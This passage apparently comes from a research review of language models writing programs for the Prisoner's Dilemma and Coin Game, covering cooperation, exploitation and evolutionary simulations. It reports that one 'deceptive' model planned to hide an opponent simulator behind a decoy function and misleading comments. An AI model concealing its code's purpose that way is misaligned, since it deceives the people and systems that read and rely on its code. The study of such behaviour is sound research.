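After the first match, only 9.9% of the programs showed no clear reaction to the opponent's previous program. All three types of model scored best against cooperative opponents. Two types exploited these opponents to some extent, but the third, the deceptive models, did not do much better than the players they faced.

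The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, even though the ability to read it defines a program game. The models still studied the opponent's code between matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat, which responds only to past moves.

One deceptive model wrote a simulator for the Coin Game. Its program copied the opponent's rule for choosing a coin, predicted the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves, and picked the move with the best result. The model planned to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program contains neither. The program also appears to pass the two coins to the copied rule in the wrong order, so it predicts that the opponent will usually go for the wrong coin. A player can therefore simulate an opponent inaccurately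 even when it has the opponent's exact code.

To see which goals would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated an evolving population of the three types, as Duclaux and colleagues did with their programs. In the Coin Game, plain score maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could persist, depending on the starting mix. These results come from a single model, with ten runs for each pairing.

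In a separate experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, without agreeing on a text beforehand. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 out of 306 cases. Checking for similarity avoids the brittleness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. However, the instructions recommended starting with cooperation and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the similarity checks may not account for all of the cooperation. Looser comparisons of text have also failed before when one program tried to fool the other, which neither program did here.
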